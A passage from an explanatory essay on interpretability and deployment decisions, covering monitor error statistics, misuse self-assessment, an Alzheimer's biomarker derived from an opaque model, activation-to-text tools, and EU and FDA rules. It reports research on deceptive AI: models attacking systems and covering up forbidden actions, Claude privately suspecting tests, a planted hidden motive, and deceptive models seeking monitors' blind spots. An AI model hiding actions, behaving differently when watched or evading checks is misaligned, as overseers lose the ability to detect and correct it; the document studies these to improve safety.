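| Share of neurons understood | Step that uses 10 neurons | Step that uses 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 74% | 5% |
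| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The gaps may well not be independent. If the unexplained neurons all worked together in the same few steps, researchers could fully understand up to 90% of the steps but would know nothing about the rest. If those neurons were spread as evenly as possible, every step could contain exactly one, and researchers would fully understand none. Someone who wants to make ordinary edits to a model might prefer the first arrangement, but it could be worse for someone looking for hidden dangerous behaviour, which might lie entirely in the part that nobody understands.

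Describing every neuron still wouldn't be enough, because neurons can do things together that their separate descriptions don't cover. Nanda told the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but there are many combinations to check. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and most computations involve more than two neurons.

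The addition network is a real example. Nanda and colleagues had a formula for most of its MLP units but couldn't say how the units combine to multiply. Yip and colleagues later filled a similar gap for a related network by explaining how its units work together. Their explanation hardly depends on what any one unit does, so more detailed descriptions of single units wouldn't have supplied it.

Cammarata is more hopeful. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer makes the others easier to work out. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts that matter for something as vague as deception. If so, the calculation above is too pessimistic, because researchers who understood nine of the ten neurons in a step could often work out the tenth. Cammarata labels as highly speculative the further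 claim that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

Researchers could test whether understanding individual neurons adds up to understanding the model. They could replace every neuron in a layer with a simulation based only on its description, then do the same for several layers at once. The model's answers should stay mostly right if the descriptions capture what matters, but they will soon go wrong if the errors from each description build up from layer to layer, even if each neuron is easy to understand on its own.

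## What partial understanding justifies in deployment

Hospitals, drug companies and AI developers have to decide what to do with models whose learned rules they only partly understand. An incomplete explanation can be enough for one decision but useless for another. It can much more easily justify rejecting a model than relying on one.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Researchers can show that a model contains a faulty mechanism by understanding only that mechanism, but to show that it contains none, they need to know about every part that could hold one. Similarly, an electrician can condemn a house's wiring after finding one burnt cable, but can't certify it after opening half the walls and finding nothing wrong, because there may be a burnt cable behind the others.

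Researchers who think they have found a fault still need to check it by running the whole model on the inputs where their explanation predicts failure. Someone who knew only the pizza method of modular addition, for example, would have expected wrong sums for numbers that the network places on opposite sides of a circle, but the networks had ways to make up for that weakness. If the model fails the check, its makers have good reason to withhold it, even if their explanation is partly wrong. Repairing the model takes more understanding, since it may have a second route to the same error, just as Othello-GPT seemed to have two ways of finding legal moves in the endgame.

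A search that finds nothing is also evidence, but how much depends on the search. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that the model has a certain kind of fault, and let d be the chance that the search would find such a fault if it were there. After a search that finds nothing,

chance of a fault = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the search would find the fault (d) | Chance of a fault after finding nothing |
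|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

One way to estimate d is to train faults into copies of a model and count how many a search team finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. The share of the model that researchers have explained is not a substitute for d, because the fault may lie entirely in the unexplained part.

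### Uses between refusal and reliance

Partial understanding can also help people who neither reject a model nor fully trust it. They can use it to identify where the model is valid, choose what to test next, monitor the model while it runs, or replace the model with a simpler rule.

An explanation of how a model works can more easily show where its predictions are unreliable than where they can be trusted. For example, a biologist who knows how heavily AlphaFold 2 depends on the sequences of related proteins has reason to doubt its predictions for proteins with few known relatives. This knowledge doesn't justify trusting its other predictions, because the predicted structures may not reflect the effect of a damaging mutation.

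Choosing tests is the least risky of these uses, because the tests supply the evidence. If the explanation is wrong, testers waste some effort but don't trust the model for a bad reason. The risk is that they test only what the explanation suggests.

How much understanding a use requires depends on its stakes, meaning how much harm an error would do and whether anyone would catch it in time:

| Grade of understanding | Claim it supports | Suitable stakes |
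|---|---|---|
| A good track record and no explanation | The model is right about as often as in its tests, on cases like those tested | Errors are cheap, or someone will notice them |
| A rough idea of what the rule depends on | These inputs are the most likely to fail | Any, if the idea only guides testing |
| A signal in the activations with a measured error rate | An alarm makes a fault more likely by a known factor | Any, if the monitor is an extra check and not the only one |
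| A known dependence, confirmed by experiments on the model | The model is unreliable outside a certain range | Any, as a reason to restrict use. Use inside the range still needs a good record there |
| A faulty mechanism, confirmed by the model's failures | The model fails on these inputs | Any, as a reason to withhold or repair it |
| A simple rule suggested by the model | The simple rule is as accurate as its own tests show | Whatever those tests justify |
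| A faithful and complete explanation over a stated range, or a proof | The model is right throughout that range | High, if someone can state exactly what "right" means |

Researchers have come close to the level of understanding in the last row only for very small networks. The record in the first row can justify more if it comes from trials, as it does for drugs with unknown mechanisms, than if it comes only from past data, as it did for the pneumonia model.

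### A monitor for rare faults

A monitor is a program that watches a model in use and raises an alarm at signs of a fault. It may read the model's outputs, or it may be a probe that reads the model's activations. Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are a simple, boring technique that works.

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of sound cases. That sounds good, but if the fault occurs once in 10,000 cases, nearly all the alarms are false. In a million cases:

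| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty (100 cases) | 90 | 10 |
| Sound (999,900 cases) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or 0.89%. In general, for a fault with frequency p, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

share of correct alarms = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When faults are rare, p is tiny, so most alarms are false unless f is tiny too. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the monitor's makers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

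The monitor may still be worth having. An alarm raises the probability of a fault about 89-fold, from 0.01% to 0.89%. A reviewer who checks only the alarms therefore finds one fault in about every 112 cases, compared with one in 10,000 when checking at random. If each check costs €5, finding a fault costs about €560, which is well worth paying to catch a fatal dose of a drug but not to catch a clumsy sentence.

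The response to an alarm also matters. Sending the case to a slower, more accurate check does little harm when the alarm is false. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 45% of the cases that set off both would be real faults, but requiring both alarms would miss 19% of faults instead of 10%. Closing a customer's account after one alarm would be indefensible, because more than 99% of the closures would be mistakes. A pattern of alarms is more informative than a single one. If a customer has 200 conversations with a model, about two should cause false alarms. Twenty alarms would be very unlikely by chance, though something harmless about that customer's work could keep setting off the monitor.

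This assumes the two error rates are right. To measure the detection rate on 100 natural faults, testers would need about a million cases and a better way of spotting the faults in them. They usually have to rely on planted faults or the judgement of another system.

Anthropic uses Claude's own assessments to monitor for misuse of its Claude models. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how a short instruction after each response prompts Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it, and gives a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those with high priority, with 1% false positives. Because the model has already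 processed the conversation, the assessment takes little extra computation.

These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss doesn't count against the monitor. The monitor has still revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, and Zhang and colleagues use it as one layer among several. It works without anyone understanding the model's activations, which supports the reliabilist view that a measured error rate can justify a use without an explanation. But it relies on a model's report about its own conversation, so it is better suited to finding harmful users than to finding a model that is hiding something.

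### A blood test suggested by an opaque model

Replacing a model with a simpler rule avoids the need to trust the model. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported an attempt to do this for Alzheimer's disease.

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and works on DNA sequences. Its training data also included methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained another network to detect Alzheimer's from what Pleiades computes about the DNA fragments that dead cells leave in the blood. According to the trade publication GEN, Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers.

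Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers looked for the basis of the Alzheimer's predictions:

1. They trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. Both methylation and the length of a DNA fragment were easy to decode, while its position in the genome was harder.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each item affected the diagnosis. Nine items accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
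3. They plotted how Pleiades represents length and found a U-shaped curve. It bends differently at certain lengths, including 167 base pairs, the usual length of DNA wound around one of the protein spools that package it, together with a short linking stretch.

The result surprised them, because earlier research had connected Alzheimer's with methylation but not with fragment length. They then built a much simpler classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled their training data, from 81 people in Oxford, and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90% of the resamples. The final rule is a weighted sum of those 11 numbers, converted into a probability.

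The researchers tested this rule on 25 people from a separate cohort, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They also built classifiers in the same way from other features. In the scores below, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Features used | Score on the separate cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
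| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

On data from people with Parkinson's, the combined classifier scored 0.51, so it may be picking up something specific to Alzheimer's.

The same researchers found the candidate biomarker and tested it, although they used an independent cohort. That cohort had only 25 people, so the intervals are wide enough to overlap, and the advantage of fragment length over methylation could be partly luck. The experiment also tested the simple rule, not the explanation of how Pleiades works. Fragment length could be a good biomarker even if the researchers were wrong about how Pleiades uses it, just as the theorem about knots is true regardless of how the network that led to it worked.

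Nobody has yet shown that Alzheimer's changes the length of the fragments. Goodfire acknowledges that the lengths might instead reflect how the data were collected. For example, if patients' blood samples had been stored in the laboratory longer than other people's, both Pleiades and the simple rule could have learned to detect the delay. Larger studies were under way when the results came out. For now, the findings justify those studies and laboratory work on the mechanism, but not using the findings to diagnose patients.

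One clear advantage of the simple rule is that another laboratory can calculate the same 11 numbers and test them on its own patients without having access to Pleiades or interpreting its activations.

### Turning activations into text

Language models do too many things to be replaced by a rule with 11 numbers, so their makers have concentrated on monitoring and investigation. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete understanding partly because models have taken unwanted actions that somebody has to investigate, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes that team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

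Investigating an incident requires less understanding of a model than guaranteeing its behavior. Investigators want to know why the model did one thing on one occasion, and they have the input, the output and possibly the activations. They can leave most of the model unexplained if it played no part in that event.

One of the tools for this work translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. They train one copy to turn an activation into a text description and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text alone:

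activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The idea is that if the second copy can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

The tool has revealed things that models didn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but the tool's descriptions of its activations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in real conversations. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may not behave as well at other times.

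Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% with only other tools. That is a large improvement, but if a real search had a 15% chance of finding a hidden motive, finding nothing would only lower the probability that one exists from 10% to 8.6%. The auditor had to identify the motive behind the habits, though, and noticing that something was wrong would presumably have been easier.

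A description can also be false. One mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. Readers can catch an error like the jacket by looking at the text, but a false claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

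In May 2026, the tool took too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because it wrote hundreds of tokens about every activation it read. By December, according to Lindsey, tools of this general kind had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This limited use is reasonable because the method often finds problems but can't show that there are none.

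### Whether imperfect checks add up

Many people have hoped that interpretability would eventually provide a primary defence against deceptive AI. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could behave perfectly in every test.
2. It would be much harder for the model to fake its internal computation.
3. So only a look inside could reliably show that the model isn't deceptive.

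Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a less absolute case for interpretability. He argues that developers can currently find ways to trick a model only by trial and error, and that better interpretability might let them block all such tricks systematically. He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, because nobody can fully set limits on what a model will do.

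Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects the three-step argument after once accepting it, objecting that the third step doesn't follow from the first two. Behavioural tests have deep flaws, but so does interpretability. Its methods produce errors, and researchers rarely have a known right answer to check their findings against. Above all, researchers can't easily show that a model has no mechanism for deception, because one might lie in the parts they haven't understood. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of high reliability, and doubts that either approach will reach it for systems far more intelligent than people.

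One reader pointed out that Apollo Research had already built probes that detect strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and unfamiliar inputs. Even 99% accuracy might not be enough when faults are rare.

Another reader proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception it contained. Like replacing the Alzheimer's model with a simple rule, this works in principle, but others doubted that it would work soon. One thought that existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of the small parts they covered. Another warned that an explanation can include more than its readers realise, for instance in the exact strengths of the items in a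 sparse autoencoder, so behaviour that nobody understood could remain in the part researchers thought they understood.

Nanda's own conclusion is that makers should combine many imperfect defences, of which interpretability is one. The case for this depends on whether the defences miss different things. Suppose that each check misses 20% of faults. The second column below assumes that the misses are independent. The third assumes that 10% of faults evade every check and the other misses are independent:

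| Number of checks | Faults missed if misses are independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

If checks share a blind spot, adding more of them soon stops helping. More checks also produce more false alarms. If three checks each give a false alarm on 1% of sound cases, about 3% of sound cases will set off at least one.

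There is some evidence that internal and external checks miss different things. During the coding tests, descriptions of Claude's activations suggested suspicion that appeared nowhere in what it wrote. Different kinds of external check can also correct one another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI found that models that often think about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one might expect the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in practice, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong absolute rates.

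Checks are hardest to make independent when a model is trying to avoid detection. Unlike an ordinary fault, a capable deceptive model might look for the checks' blind spots. Researchers in *AI control* therefore plan for the case where every attempt to detect deception fails. They try to limit what a model can do, for example by denying it access to important systems. If a model's makers can't justify trusting it with a dangerous use, they can give it a less dangerous one.

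Nanda is also cautious about the forecast, because AI systems doing research in large numbers might make discoveries that people wouldn't, and nobody can predict those well. AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, so this qualification is serious. It is a reason to keep working on interpretability, but not to rely today on what that work may achieve later.

### What the EU requires

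The European Union's AI Act doesn't require anyone to explain the rule a model has learned. Its main demands apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires makers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid relying on it too readily, overrule it and stop it.

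A maker could probably meet much of Article 13 by reporting a well-measured error rate and stating clearly where the model is valid. Article 14 is harder to satisfy in substance. Giving someone the power to overrule a model helps only if that person can tell when the model is wrong, and for many opaque models nobody can. An overseer who has to examine 112 alarms to find one fault may also stop taking the alarms seriously.

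These duties don't apply yet. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of them were due to take effect. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, credit, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
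| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. An opaque diagnostic system that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore avoid these duties for years, although medical device law would still apply.

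Under the Omnibus, organisations that use high-risk systems will still have to make sure that the people overseeing those systems are competent to do so, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. Other rules on "transparency" have applied since 2 August 2026, but they use the word differently. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes, both of which a company can do without knowing anything about how its model works.

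The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It would not normally cover a structure predictor in a university laboratory, even if the laboratory relies heavily on the predictions.

### Credibility for a context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes an approach closer to the table of grades and stakes. In January 2025, it published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft asks whether a model is *credible* for a particular *context of use*, meaning the specific role of the model in answering a specific question. Credibility is trust in the model's performance in that role, based on evidence the company has collected. The company works through seven steps:

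1. It states the question that the model will help to answer.
2. It defines the context of use.
3. It assesses the risk of using the model.
4. It plans how to establish the model's credibility.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The risk in the third step depends on the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants a model to identify trial participants at low risk of this reaction, who could go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The model alone would make the decision, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks how much liquid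 is in vials of an injectable drug. An error could be serious, but the manufacturer also tests a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

An opaque model can still qualify under this framework. A company may use evidence about the model's internal workings, but it can also rely on good data and tests that match the context of use. The hard part is showing that they match. Deciding which patients to send home is almost the same problem as the pneumonia model's, and a company could make the same mistake by testing on patients who had all received close observation.

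FDA guidance, whether draft or final, recommends an approach but doesn't legally bind companies. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use and checks proportionate to risk. The 2025 draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so a company may use AlphaFold to look for a promising molecule without following its seven steps. The evidence for the drug then has to come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

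How accurate the fragment-length test for Alzheimer's needs to be depends on how it is used. A drug company might use the test only to decide which volunteers to invite for a brain scan, and let the scan determine who enters a trial. A false positive would then lead to one unnecessary scan, and a false negative would lose one volunteer. If larger studies confirmed a score near 0.78, the test might be adequate for that role. The same score would be far too low for a doctor who wanted to start treatment based on the blood test alone.
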